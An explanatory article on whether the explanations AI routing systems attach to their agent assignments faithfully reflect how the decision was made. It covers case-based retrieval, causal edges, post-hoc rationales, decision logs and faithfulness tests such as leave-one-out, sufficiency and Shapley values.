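# Explanations of routing decisions that cite learned patterns, similarity scores and causal links

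## What the explanation says and what would make it true

A routing decision is the choice of which model, agent or queue will handle a given task. An agent is a program built around a language model that can also act, for example by running code or querying a database. Companies that run several AI models face this choice with every task because the models differ in price, speed and skill. The component that makes the choice is called the router. Some routers keep records of earlier tasks and attach to each decision an explanation that cites similar past tasks and their outcomes. An operator might read the explanation to trace a bad assignment or to judge whether to trust the next one. Both uses assume that the explanation describes what actually determined the decision. Whether it does depends on how the router works.

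A short invented record shows the usual ingredients:

> Task: The login page times out after two minutes and staff have to start again.
> Assigned to: Agent B
> Explanation: This task resembles case 212, "login time-outs after the server move" (similarity 0.87). Agent B resolved case 212. Recorded cause: Agent B repaired the session store → the time-outs stopped.

Case 212 is a stored pattern, a record of a past task, the action taken and the outcome, which the system keeps in full or as a summary for reuse. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes three operations on such records. Formation extracts only what may be useful later from the agent's activity. Evolution merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. Retrieval builds a query from the present task and returns the content that matches. Case 212 may therefore differ from what happened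 on the day of the server move, because one process chose what to keep and another may since have merged the entry with similar ones.

To find case 212 among perhaps thousands of others, the router usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A program can then compare two texts by the distance between their embeddings. The similarity score is computed from two embeddings and is meant to express how alike the texts are, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that agent B has an 87% chance of succeeding.

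The arrow in the last line is a causal edge, a stored link that represents one recorded event or choice as the cause of another. This is a much stronger claim than saying that one came after the other. For example, Agent B may have repaired the session store five minutes before a colleague restarted the server, and the restart rather than the repair may have fixed the problem.

Each line of the record is true under different conditions. The description of case 212 is true if the log is right. The score is correct if the formula gives 0.87 for the two embeddings. The causal edge is true, roughly, if the time-outs would have continued without agent B's repair. The reader also infers something the record doesn't state, that the router sent the task to agent B *because of* these things. Whether that is true depends on how the router computed its decision, and it can be false even if every line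 is correct.

### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why agent B got the task may want to know what in the computation produced the choice, what justifies it, or what evidence suggests that it will work. A choice can be justified without evidence that it will work, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused. A company rule that only audited agents may touch production servers justifies sending the task to agent B, but it has no bearing on whether agent B can fix a time-out. A long run of successes by agent C is evidence that agent C would fix it, even if agent C costs ten times as much and the choice would be hard to defend.

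The distinction between producing an answer and justifying it is an old one in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves a new problem by reusing the solution to a stored one. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, treat transparency (how the system produced its answer) and justification (why the answer is a good one) as separate goals of explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what AI can learn from philosophy and psychology, also notes that a justification need not be intended to describe the actual decision process.

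The philosopher Donald Davidson made the corresponding point about people in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still have done it for some other reason. Philosophers now commonly distinguish normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to favour the action and is guided by (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, "Reasons for Action"). A router need not regard anything as favouring its output, so the parallel is loose. Its nearest equivalent to a motivating reason is whatever part of its computation determined the output.

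Suppose that two routers print the invented record word for word. One finds the three stored cases closest to the new task and gives the task to whichever agent resolved most of them. The other uses a keyword rule that sends any task containing "login" to agent B. After the rule assigns the task, a separate program searches the store for a similar case that agent B resolved and prints it. In both systems, case 212 is real, the score is correct, and the record offers some evidence that agent B will handle the task well. An operator could cite the record to defend either system's assignment. But in the keyword system, deleting case 212 would change only the text of the explanation, not the assignment.

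It does not help much to learn that a router retrieved the case before it decided. Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice of action as a function,

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $m_t$ is the content retrieved from memory and $Q$ is the task specification. Retrieved cases are one input among several, and a function can accept an input and still give the same output whatever that input contains.

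### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The standard terms for this gap are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its decision, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. One of its examples of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which then writes an explanation for each decision of another model. It learns to produce explanations that people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties them to what the other model computed.

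They also imagine a system that highlights the words a prediction was supposedly based on. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system do better at their task because they learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. The highlighting is useful even though it has no connection to the model's reasoning, so better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

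The reverse combination is less common in products. If the keyword router printed "assigned to agent B because the text contains 'login'", the explanation would be faithful, but many operators would find it thin. The record with case 212 reads better, probably in large part because of the causal edge. Miller concludes from the literature that people find references to causes more satisfying than references to probabilities or statistical relationships. He also points out that an explainer who wants to win trust may have different goals from a listener who wants to understand, and that persuasion might then matter more than giving the true cause.

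Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A team that asks its engineers to rate the quality of routing explanations is therefore measuring plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the store and checking whether the decision changes.

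A plausible explanation is enough for some purposes, but for others one that is convincing and wrong may be the worst possible outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who takes the explanation of a reoffending prediction to be the model's reasoning. American credit law also requires more than plausibility. A lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that under the official interpretation of the rules these must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". One purpose of these notices is to discourage discrimination, and a lender could defeat that purpose by disclosing a harmless reason in place of the real one. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

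Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so one can assess it only against a definite claim, which many explanations don't make. Their analysis concerns explanations that pick out features of the input, but the same problem arises for cited cases. "Because of case 212" could mean that agent B would not have got the task without case 212, or that case 212 was enough on its own to cause the choice.

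Suppose that, in the voting router, agent B resolved the three nearest cases (212, 305 and 340) and agent A resolved the next two. Deleting case 212 moves one of agent A's cases into third place, but agent B still wins by two votes to one, so the first reading is false. The second reading is true because agent B would also win if case 212 were the only case in the store.

A formal definition of causation gives a third answer. Miller summarises the account of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, on which a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if

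- the events and the outcome both happened;
- the outcome would not have happened had the events been different in some way;
- the set contains nothing superfluous.

Deleting cases 212 and 305 together would send the task to agent A, but deleting either alone would not. Under this informal version of the definition, the pair is a cause, as are the other two pairs, and case 212 is part of that cause.

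An explanation can also cite a backup mechanism that would have produced the choice but didn't. Miller's survey gives the example of a driver who presses the remote control of a car that his wife has already unlocked with the key. The button would have unlocked the car if she hadn't. Similarly, suppose a router applies a keyword rule first and takes a vote among cases only when no rule fits. If a rule chooses agent B, the cited cases did not cause that choice, even if the vote would also have chosen B.

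An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard strict faithfulness as close to unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They want researchers to ask instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A router's explanations might be quite faithful for login problems, where the store holds dozens of close cases, but poor for a kind of task the router has handled only twice.

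### Explanations added afterwards and models open to reading

The program that searches for a matching case after the keyword rule has fired produces a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate step generates it after the decision rather than deriving it from the computation that made the decision. The alternative is a model that a person can read directly, often called "inherently interpretable". The keyword rule is one such model, and so is the vote, as long as the explanation lists the votes.

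An explanation produced after the fact, or "post-hoc", can still be accurate. For example, a separate program could look up which cases voted and report them correctly. But nothing in how such an explanation is produced guarantees its accuracy, and the standard objections to explaining learning systems this way start from there. Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of the label "inherently interpretable", which they see as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights that many language models place on different parts of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on that. A voting router calls for the same caution, because the vote may be easy to read while the embeddings that selected the voting cases are not.

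### Why this agent and not that one

An operator who asks about a routing decision usually has an alternative in mind. Miller calls it one of the most important findings for explainable AI that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they don't mention the alternative. He uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, in which the fact is what happened and the foil is what the questioner expected instead. The answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on the foil. "She was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

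It is harder to say what counts as an answer. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lewis held that an answer must cite a cause of the fact (going to Monash) that would not have been a cause of the foil (going to Oxford). The invitation from Monash passes this test. Lipton objects that it would still pass if Oxford had also invited him, even though it would then not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton instead proposes looking for a cause in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

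Agent B's success with case 212 is like the invitation from Monash. It helps explain why agent B rather than agent A got the task only if agent A has no comparable success in the store. If agent A resolved case 118, which scores 0.86 against the new task, the record cites one agent's success and omits the other's. To explain why agent B was chosen over agent A, the record would have to name the rejected agent, give that agent's closest counterpart to case 212, and identify the point in the computation where the two agents' results diverged.

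With a different foil the answer changes. Agent C may have lost out because it has no permission to open the session store, in which case past successes don't enter into it. Miller also reports a classification by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that includes contrasts between objects and contrasts over time. Both occur in routing. "Why did this ticket go to agent B when its near-twin went to agent A?" calls for a comparison of two tasks. "Why do login problems go to agent B now, when they went to agent A in March?" calls for a history of the store, which the record doesn't contain. (Van Bouwel and Weber themselves deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. On their view some people just want to know how a fact came about, and for them the record would need an unbroken causal chain.)

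A contrastive question is easier to answer than a full one because the explanation can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete account of the causes of the smoke would include much that also keeps the car running, and an owner who removed one of those causes might only disable the engine. An account of why the car smokes *rather than* running normally points to the fault. An operator with a misrouted task is in much the same situation. Printing one full explanation for agent B and another for agent A isn't enough, because, as Miller notes, that leaves the reader to find the difference.

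The two agents may also differ in several ways. Agent B might have more votes and a lower price but a longer queue, and Lipton leaves open how an account should treat differences that favor opposite outcomes. A router's code narrows down the relevant differences, since only those that enter the computation can have affected the choice. In the voting example, the answer to "why agent B and not agent A?" is that agent B resolved all three of the nearest cases and agent A's best case came fourth. For the keyword router, the answer is that the task contained the word "login", and the answer should not cite any past case.

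## How the router decides and where its explanation comes from

A task usually passes through six steps, though some routers skip one or change the order. For the login complaint in the invented record, the router embeds the text, searches the store, scores the matches, chooses an agent, writes a log entry and prints an explanation.

The search for similar past tasks can miss the nearest records before the router makes its choice, so the "closest case" in an explanation may be only the closest one that the search found. Searches of a large store rarely compare the new task with every record. They use an index that finds most of the nearest records quickly but occasionally misses one, and compressing the embeddings to save memory causes more misses. RuVector's developers report that the heaviest compression in their open-source embedding database lowers recall (the share of the truly nearest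 records that a search finds) from 100% to 85% on a million embeddings.

For the explanation, though, the main question is whether the matches feed into the choice at all.

### Three ways to connect the matches to the choice

The simplest routers choose by applying a fixed rule to the matches. The voting router does this, as does Aurelio AI's *Semantic Router*, where a developer gives each route some example inputs and the router compares the embedding of a new input with theirs. A faithful explanation lists the matches the rule used, states the rule, and gives the rule's result for the rejected agent.

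An explanation also has to use the scores as the rule used them. RuVector's source code on docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for software written in Rust, includes a function that fetches the stored situations closest to the present one and returns the action with the highest Q-value, a stored estimate of how much reward the action will bring. Similarity determines which records the function compares but has no further effect. If the function fetches one record with similarity 0.95 and a Q-value of 0.4, and another with similarity 0.60 and a Q-value of 0.9, it returns the action from the second record. An explanation that cited the first record's high similarity would be citing a record whose action was not chosen.

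A language model can also make the choice. The router pastes case 212 and its neighbours into a prompt, and the model outputs "agent B". No written rule connects the cases to this answer, which might have depended on case 212, on the description of agent B elsewhere in the prompt, or on patterns learned in training. A faithful explanation needs the exact prompt and evidence that changing the cited part would have changed the choice. The model can also generate an explanation, but that is another output whose accuracy needs checking.

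In the remaining arrangement, the system looks up the matches after it has chosen a model. The keyword router with its separate search program did this, as would any system that added similar past cases to a trained classifier's decisions. LLM Semantic Router's *System Architecture* describes a router that classifies each request into a category and uses the category to choose a model. A faithful explanation of its decision names the category. It may also cite past cases, but only as evidence that the chosen model will do well. Keyword rules are even easier to explain. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) presents this as their main advantage over machine-learning models, since an engineer can trace exactly which words triggered which rule.

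A single product may combine these arrangements. LLM Semantic Router first checks a cache of earlier answers. If it finds a close enough request, it returns the old answer without running the classifier. The explanation therefore has to start with whether the task was answered from the cache or went on to the classifier.

### Ruflo's recommendation and its rationale

Ruflo is an open-source project that adds teams of agents, a shared memory and routing to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ruflo's *Intelligence Routing* (2026) sets out the routing workflow as instructions for Claude Code:

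1. Call `hooks_route` with the task description. It returns a recommended agent, a confidence and some reasoning.
2. Call `hooks_model-route` to pick one of Anthropic's models (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus).
3. Search for similar past patterns.
4. Ask for a prediction of the outcome.
5. Start the recommended agent on the recommended model.
6. If the user added the option `--why`, call `hooks_explain` and show the rationale.
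7. When the task ends, report success or failure, which trains the router.

The pattern search comes after the agent recommendation, and its results aren't used in the choice under the instructions. If Claude Code showed those patterns to the user as the reasons for the recommendation, it would be citing material it looked up afterwards. The instructions don't settle how Ruflo decides, though, because `hooks_route` may run its own search and find the same patterns. Claude Code's language model could also read the search results and start a different agent from the one recommended.

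Ruflo's README suggests that matches do reach a language model. It lists "ranked context" from memory as an input to every routing decision. When a memory search returns a pattern scoring above 0.7, the match is strong and the model should use the pattern. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the model should adapt it, and anything lower counts as weak. The README's diagram of the routing layer also contains a router trained by Q-learning (a method that learns from rewards) and eight expert networks. An explanation of a particular decision would have to identify which of these components determined it.

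Past patterns may have no bearing on some tasks. According to PolicyLayer's *hooks_route*, an entry in a registry of tools for AI agents, the call recommends one of three tiers. The lowest tier uses a fixed program and no language model to make mechanical edits, such as replacing `var` with `const` in JavaScript. The faithful explanation there is the type of edit. In this entry, `hooks_route` also returns a model, whereas in the workflow it returns an agent, so the project's descriptions disagree on what the call decides.

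The published descriptions do not establish whether `hooks_explain` reads a record that the router saved when it decided or works out the reasons again on request. PolicyLayer's *hooks_explain* describes the call as explaining the decision "with full transparency" and shows an example call with no arguments, so nothing in the call identifies a past decision. This is weak evidence of how the call works, because the registry lists no parameters for `hooks_route` either, and that call clearly needs a task.

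SkillsMP's *intelligence-route*, a fuller copy of the workflow, has a command for an explanation that passes the topic "routing decision" but no identifier, while its command for reporting an outcome includes a task number. This is equally consistent with composing a general account of routing and with fetching the latest saved decision. An earlier design, described in the January 2026 documentation that Socket's *@claude-flow/hooks* reproduces, avoided part of this problem by letting the caller request an explanation in the same call that returns the recommendation. Its list of tools has no separate one for explaining. Even so, that call could produce the reasons through a different process from the one that made the choice.

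The difference matters because the router keeps learning. It is trained on reports of success and failure, and Ruflo raises the confidence of useful patterns and lowers that of unused ones. If `hooks_explain` recomputes the reasons, an operator who asks on Friday about Monday's assignment gets an answer based on the store as it stands on Friday. The workflow's developers say the rationale makes the choice auditable, but that would be hard to defend if the reasons are recomputed.

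Reading the code behind the call would show whether it reads a saved record or recomputes its reasons, and an experiment could provide partial evidence. An engineer could route a task, save the rationale, delete the patterns it cites and request the rationale again. If the new rationale no longer cites those patterns, the call is probably not reading a complete saved record. If the rationale stays the same, the call may be reading a record or recomputing reasons from something other than the deleted patterns.

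### How ruvector-core scores a causal edge

Ruflo includes several RuVector components, and RuVector's core library contains a published example of a score that combines similarity with recorded causes. The code below shows how such a score can work, but not whether `hooks_route` uses it.

The function is in version 2.0.5 of the library, ruvector-core, in the file RuVector's *AgenticDB API Compatibility Layer*. It ranks stored causal edges by

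$$U = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + \beta \cdot \text{causal\_uplift} - \gamma \cdot \text{latency},$$

where the caller sets the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each query. If the caller wants $k$ edges, the function fetches up to $2k$ of the nearest ones, computes $U$ for each, sorts them and keeps the top $k$. It returns edges, so some other component still has to choose an agent.

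The three terms mean less than they suggest. Whoever adds an edge supplies a list of causes, a list of effects, a confidence and a description of the context. The library embeds only the context description. Similarity is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between that embedding and the query's embedding. A high score therefore means that the context description is close to the query, whatever causes the edge lists. How well this closeness tracks similarity in meaning depends on the embedding.

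Uplift ordinarily means how much a choice changes the success rate, and estimating it requires comparing against what happens without that choice. In this code, the `causal_uplift` field holds the confidence number that the caller entered when adding the edge, not an estimate of uplift. The library also stores an observation count for each edge, initially set to 1, but the ranking doesn't use it.

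Latency is the time since the query began, not how fast an agent works or how long an edge's effect took to appear. The function scores edges one after another, so later edges get a slightly larger penalty, which could decide a near-tie if $\gamma$ were large.

Suppose that two edges come back for the login complaint. Edge X links agent B's repair of the session store to the end of the time-outs. Edge Y links agent A's restart of the server to the same effect. With illustrative weights $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and latency ignored, the scores are:

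| Edge | Distance | Similarity | Confidence | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 |
| Y | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.49 + 0.18 = 0.67 |

Edge Y ranks first, although edge X is more similar to the task, because the person who stored edge Y entered a confidence of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.65 the two edges would tie, and at 0.6 edge Y would score 0.61 and edge X would lead. The weights matter just as much, since with $\beta = 0.1$ edge X leads by 0.59 to 0.58.

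Edge Y ranks first because whoever stored it gave it a confidence of 0.9, while edge X got 0.3. It would be wrong to explain the ranking by saying that Y resembles the task, because X resembles it more. Saying that Y has a higher "causal uplift" would repeat the field name correctly but still mislead almost any reader.

Other names in the file also don't match what the code does. The library stores each past task as an episode, with the actions taken and a critique of how it went, but it embeds the critique, not the task description. A search for "similar episodes" therefore finds past tasks whose critiques resemble the new query. Another function turns sequences of actions into reusable skills if they pass a "success threshold", but it compares the threshold with the number of steps in the sequence, so five failed steps would pass a threshold of five. The developers mark this function as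 simplified, and a serious deployment might replace it. Still, an explanation that cited one of these skills as a learned pattern would imply a record of success that the code never checked.

The default embeddings weaken the similarity term further. The developers warn at the top of the file that these are placeholders that compare characters, not meaning, so "dog" is similar to "god" but not to "cat". A complaint that staff "keep getting signed out" might score poorly against "the login page times out" even if the fault were the same. Users can plug in a proper embedding model, and Ruflo's README lists one, MiniLM, so the warning doesn't necessarily apply to Ruflo.

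A later copy of the file on docs.rs has the same scoring lines, and its comments still describe the default embeddings as not semantic. The introduction to RuVector's core library also still included the warning in version 2.2.3. The library had reached version 2.3.0 by July 2026. The README for that release covers the database but does not mention the utility formula, so it does not show whether the scoring has changed.

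### What a log written at the time can prove

A system can avoid reconstructing its reasons by recording them as it decides. skills.sh's *Explanation Traces*, a set of instructions for a coding agent, requires the coding agent to answer only from a log file when a user asks why the system picked an agent. Another component writes this log during the session. Each entry holds the time, the type of decision, the option chosen, the alternatives, the evidence and the request that prompted the decision. One sample entry records the choice of a code reviewer over two others and the phrase in the request that triggered it. If the file doesn't exist, the coding agent must say so and explain how to turn logging on. If an entry has no evidence, the coding agent must point out that the log shows what the system decided but not why.

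Some agent platforms record more detail. They log an event for each routing condition the router tests, with the result and the values available at that moment, and a different event when a condition refers to a value that nobody has supplied yet. This helps an operator find out why a billing question never reached the billing agent, because a false condition and a missing value need different fixes. The operator has to check the logging level first, since less detailed settings hide some events.

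If the router tests fixed conditions in order and takes the first that matches, this log and the list of conditions give a nearly complete explanation. The operator can see which conditions failed and which one succeeded, and can work out what would have happened otherwise. When a condition is a sentence such as "the request is about billing" and a language model judges whether it holds, however, the log records the verdict but not what led the model to it.

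When an explanation cites past cases, a log shows which ones the router retrieved and when. If the log is right and the router retrieved case 212 after choosing agent B, case 212 did not influence that choice. Retrieving the case earlier would not prove that it did, since a router can retrieve a case without using it.

The evidence field also needs care, because a program has to fill it in. A rule-based router can copy the matching rule into the log. Another system might ask a language model to write a sentence about why it chose agent B, then save that sentence. This would be a post-hoc explanation, even though it was saved around the time of the decision.

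Protection against tampering does not ensure that an explanation was accurate when the system wrote it. The later copy of the ruvector-core file includes a "witness log", in which each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the previous entry. Editing an old entry breaks its link to the next one. Even if the editor recomputes all the links, an auditor who has kept the latest hash somewhere safe can detect the change. If the auditor finds no change, they know only that the wording is the same as when the system wrote it.

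A log is most useful for finding out what mattered in a decision when it holds enough to rerun that decision with something changed. For a computed choice, it needs to record the task, the state of the store, the embedding model, the scoring code and the weights. The ruvector-core function returns the similarity, the stored confidence and the total for each edge, but not the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the calling program has to save those. An engineer who has them can change edge Y's confidence to 0.6, rerun the ranking and see edge X move into first place.

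## Pattern matches: whether the cited cases decided the outcome

An engineer can test a cited case, like a causal edge, by changing it and rerunning the decision. The test is easiest to follow in a nearest-neighbour router, which decides by vote, because anyone with the records can recount the votes by hand.

### Counting one vote

A typical nearest-neighbour router works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of the new task.
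2. Score each stored pattern by its similarity to the task.
3. Keep the $k$ highest-scoring patterns and drop any below a minimum score.
4. For each agent, add up the scores of the kept patterns that the agent resolved.
5. Give the task to the agent with the highest total.

The router in the login example was a simpler version, which counts each pattern as one vote in step 4 and ignores its score.

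Suppose a new complaint reads "suspended users can still download reports through an old link". The router keeps up to five patterns with scores of at least 0.80, and five qualify. The security agent resolved two of them, which scored 0.91 and 0.88. The backend agent, which looks after server code, resolved the other three, which scored 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. Whatever the scores measure, the backend agent wins because its scores add up to 2.58 and the security agent's add up to 1.79.

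The closest match supports the agent that lost, so an explanation that printed only that match would cite a security case as the reason for a backend assignment. If it printed only the backend agent's best case, at 0.87, readers would probably assume that no stored case was closer. An accurate explanation needs all five cases and both totals.

### Removing one case at a time

The leave-one-out test removes one cited item and reruns the decision to see whether the outcome changes. The table shows the result for each of the five cases. The last column gives the backend agent's share of the vote, which is its total divided by the sum of both totals.

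| Case removed | Backend total | Security total | Choice | Backend share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 1.79 | Backend | 0.59 |
| 0.91 (security) | 2.58 | 0.88 | Backend | 0.75 |
| 0.88 (security) | 2.58 | 0.91 | Backend | 0.74 |
| 0.87 (backend) | 1.71 | 1.79 | Security | 0.49 |
| 0.86 (backend) | 1.72 | 1.79 | Security | 0.49 |
| 0.85 (backend) | 1.73 | 1.79 | Security | 0.49 |

Removing any one of the three backend cases, including the least similar of the five cases, sends the task to the security agent. The most similar case counted against the decision, and removing it changes only the margin.

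The result also depends on whether an engineer removes a case from this vote only or deletes its record from the store. Removing it from the vote shows what the vote rested on, while deleting the record shows what the router would have done without it. The result of a deletion can depend on a case that the explanation never mentions. In the table, four cases vote after each removal because no sixth case reached the minimum score. If the store had held a sixth case, resolved by the backend agent and scoring 0.84, it would have replaced any case that was deleted. Deleting the 0.87 case would then have left the backend agent ahead by 2.55 to 1.79, and none of the five cases would have been necessary.

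### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Leave-one-out tests cases singly, but explanations usually cite a list. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for lists in 2020. They wrote them for highlighted words in a text, and Shanklin and colleagues restate both in their study of faithfulness criteria. The measures carry over to votes with little change. Let $C$ be the set of cases that voted, $R$ the cases that the explanation cites, and $s(\cdot)$ the winning agent's share when only the cases in the brackets vote. Then

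$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(C) - s(R),$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(C) - s(C \setminus R),$$

where $C \setminus R$ means the voting cases that the explanation left out. Sufficiency measures how much support for the choice disappears when only the cited cases vote, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the cited cases don't vote, so higher is better.

A short explanation of the backend assignment cites only the 0.87 case, while a longer one also cites the 0.91, 0.86 and 0.85 cases.

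| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Share if only the cited cases vote | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.41 | −0.15 |
| Share if the cited cases don't vote | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The short list is the better explanation by sufficiency and the long list is better by comprehensiveness, so a team that reported only one measure could favor either list, depending on the measure it chose.

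Sufficiency is a poor test for votes when it stands alone. Any single backend case gets a share of 1.00, since nobody votes against it, and a case with a score of 0.80 would do as well as one with 0.87. A program that searched the store for one agreeable case would get a perfect result every time. (The three backend cases together do as well as possible on both measures, but that list still hides the two closer matches that favoured the security agent.)

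### When the cases all agree

Suppose now that the backend agent resolved all five cases. Removing any one of them leaves the agent's share at 1.00, so leave-one-out gives every case an effect of zero. Taken literally, this result means that none of the five cases mattered, although together they were the whole basis for the choice. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. It is likely to be common in a good store, because routine tasks have many close precedents with the same outcome.

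Part of the trouble comes from measuring the share. An engineer could instead measure the margin, the winner's total minus the runner-up's. In the unanimous vote, each case adds its own score to the margin, so leave-one-out gives each case a value between 0.85 and 0.91 instead of zero. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also no longer conflict. Each case raises or lowers the margin by a fixed amount, so a list that does better on one measure always does better on the other. In the contested vote, the long list now does better on both.

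However, an operator usually wants to know whether the task would have gone elsewhere without a particular case, and in the unanimous vote, removing any single case still wouldn't have changed the destination. The cases' contributions to the margin also add up only because this router sums scores. A language model that reads five cases in a prompt has no such totals.

The engineer can instead divide the credit among the cases using the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, the engineer adds the cases to the vote one at a time, records how much each changes the share, and averages those changes over all possible orders. If an empty vote counts as a share of zero, the first case added in the unanimous vote raises the share from 0 to 1.00 and the rest add nothing. Each of the five cases comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.2. That is more sensible than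 zero, but a reader could mistake 0.2 for the amount the share would fall without the case.

### Choosing which test to apply

Shanklin and colleagues show that such disagreements among tests are general. They construct a toy model with four on–off features and three explanations of one output, then score the explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity compares the effects an explanation predicts with the actual changes in the output. Each measure ranks a different explanation first.

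To locate the disagreement they write faithfulness tests in one form,

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\left[\,\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\,\right],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the score that the model gives to the output in question. The formula has three parts, and $\Sigma$ stands for a particular choice of all three:

- $\nu$ determines the comparisons, that is, which altered inputs the evaluator sets beside the real one;
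- $\ell$ grades the model's response to each comparison;
- $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades into one number, usually by averaging.

Eight published measures fit this form. In the router example, comprehensiveness compares the full vote with a vote that leaves out the cited cases, and gives a better grade the more the winner's share falls. Sufficiency uses a vote of only the cited cases, and gives a better grade the higher the winner's share. Each measure makes a single comparison, so it has no results to combine. The two lists swap places because the measures differ in the first two parts of the form.

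Shanklin and colleagues leave out tests that alter the model, such as retraining it without some of its data. Their form of test applies to removing a case from a single vote, if the retrieved cases count as input. Deleting a record from the store is closer to altering the model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because the explanation itself makes no definite claim, so each measure supplies a different one. They reject two other interpretations: that the measures reflect rival ideas of what faithfulness is, and that they are imperfect measurements of the same quantity and would agree if measurement improved. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for the one correct measure, and an evaluator has to defend a choice of measure for a particular use.

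Shanklin and colleagues use the American credit-refusal notice as their case study. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in the notice. The procedure groups related data into factors, compares the applicant with a reference profile of someone the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure, considering what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require, and what purposes the notice serves.

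The reference profile is the easier of the two. The bank's researchers used a favourable profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile on each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the passing score, and three considerations support this. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. One of the official examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the passing score is less useful for that.

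Dividing an effect among interacting factors is harder to justify. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

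That seems to favour ranking factors by what happens when each changes alone, which is leave-one-out again. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. They conclude that the goal of helping applicants find errors is a reason against the Shapley ranking but doesn't determine what should replace it.

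An operator who suspects that one corrupted record caused a bad routing assignment should delete single records and see whether the assignment changes. A reviewer who wants to know whether an explanation left out cases that mattered should check comprehensiveness and require the explanation to list the losing agent's cases too. When many cases agree, both should also remove groups of cases, because removing just one won't change the choice.

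### How well routers that vote perform

Voting routers have performed about as well as any other kind of router, at least on public benchmarks. This matters because exact citations would be of little use if the routers made poor choices.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared nearest-neighbour routers with learned ones, including neural networks that are much harder to read. In Li's main version, the router finds the $k$ stored queries closest to the new one, averages the score and the cost that each model recorded on them, and picks the model with the best value of

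$$\text{average score} - \lambda \times \text{average cost},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the user cares about price. A faithful explanation of such a choice has to report the costs and $\lambda$ as well as the cases, because the same neighbours can lead to a different model when $\lambda$ changes.

Li scored each router out of 100 on how well it traded quality against cost, averaged over ten text benchmarks. Random choice scored 40.35 and perfect foresight 64.91. The nearest-neighbour router with $k = 100$ scored 52.68. A plain linear model (53.14) and two other learned routers did slightly better, while a small neural network (51.71) and a router built on a graph of queries and models (51.82) did slightly worse. When Li trained routers on one dataset and tested them on others, the nearest-neighbour router lost the fewest points, 2.63, while the worst of the others lost 6.67.

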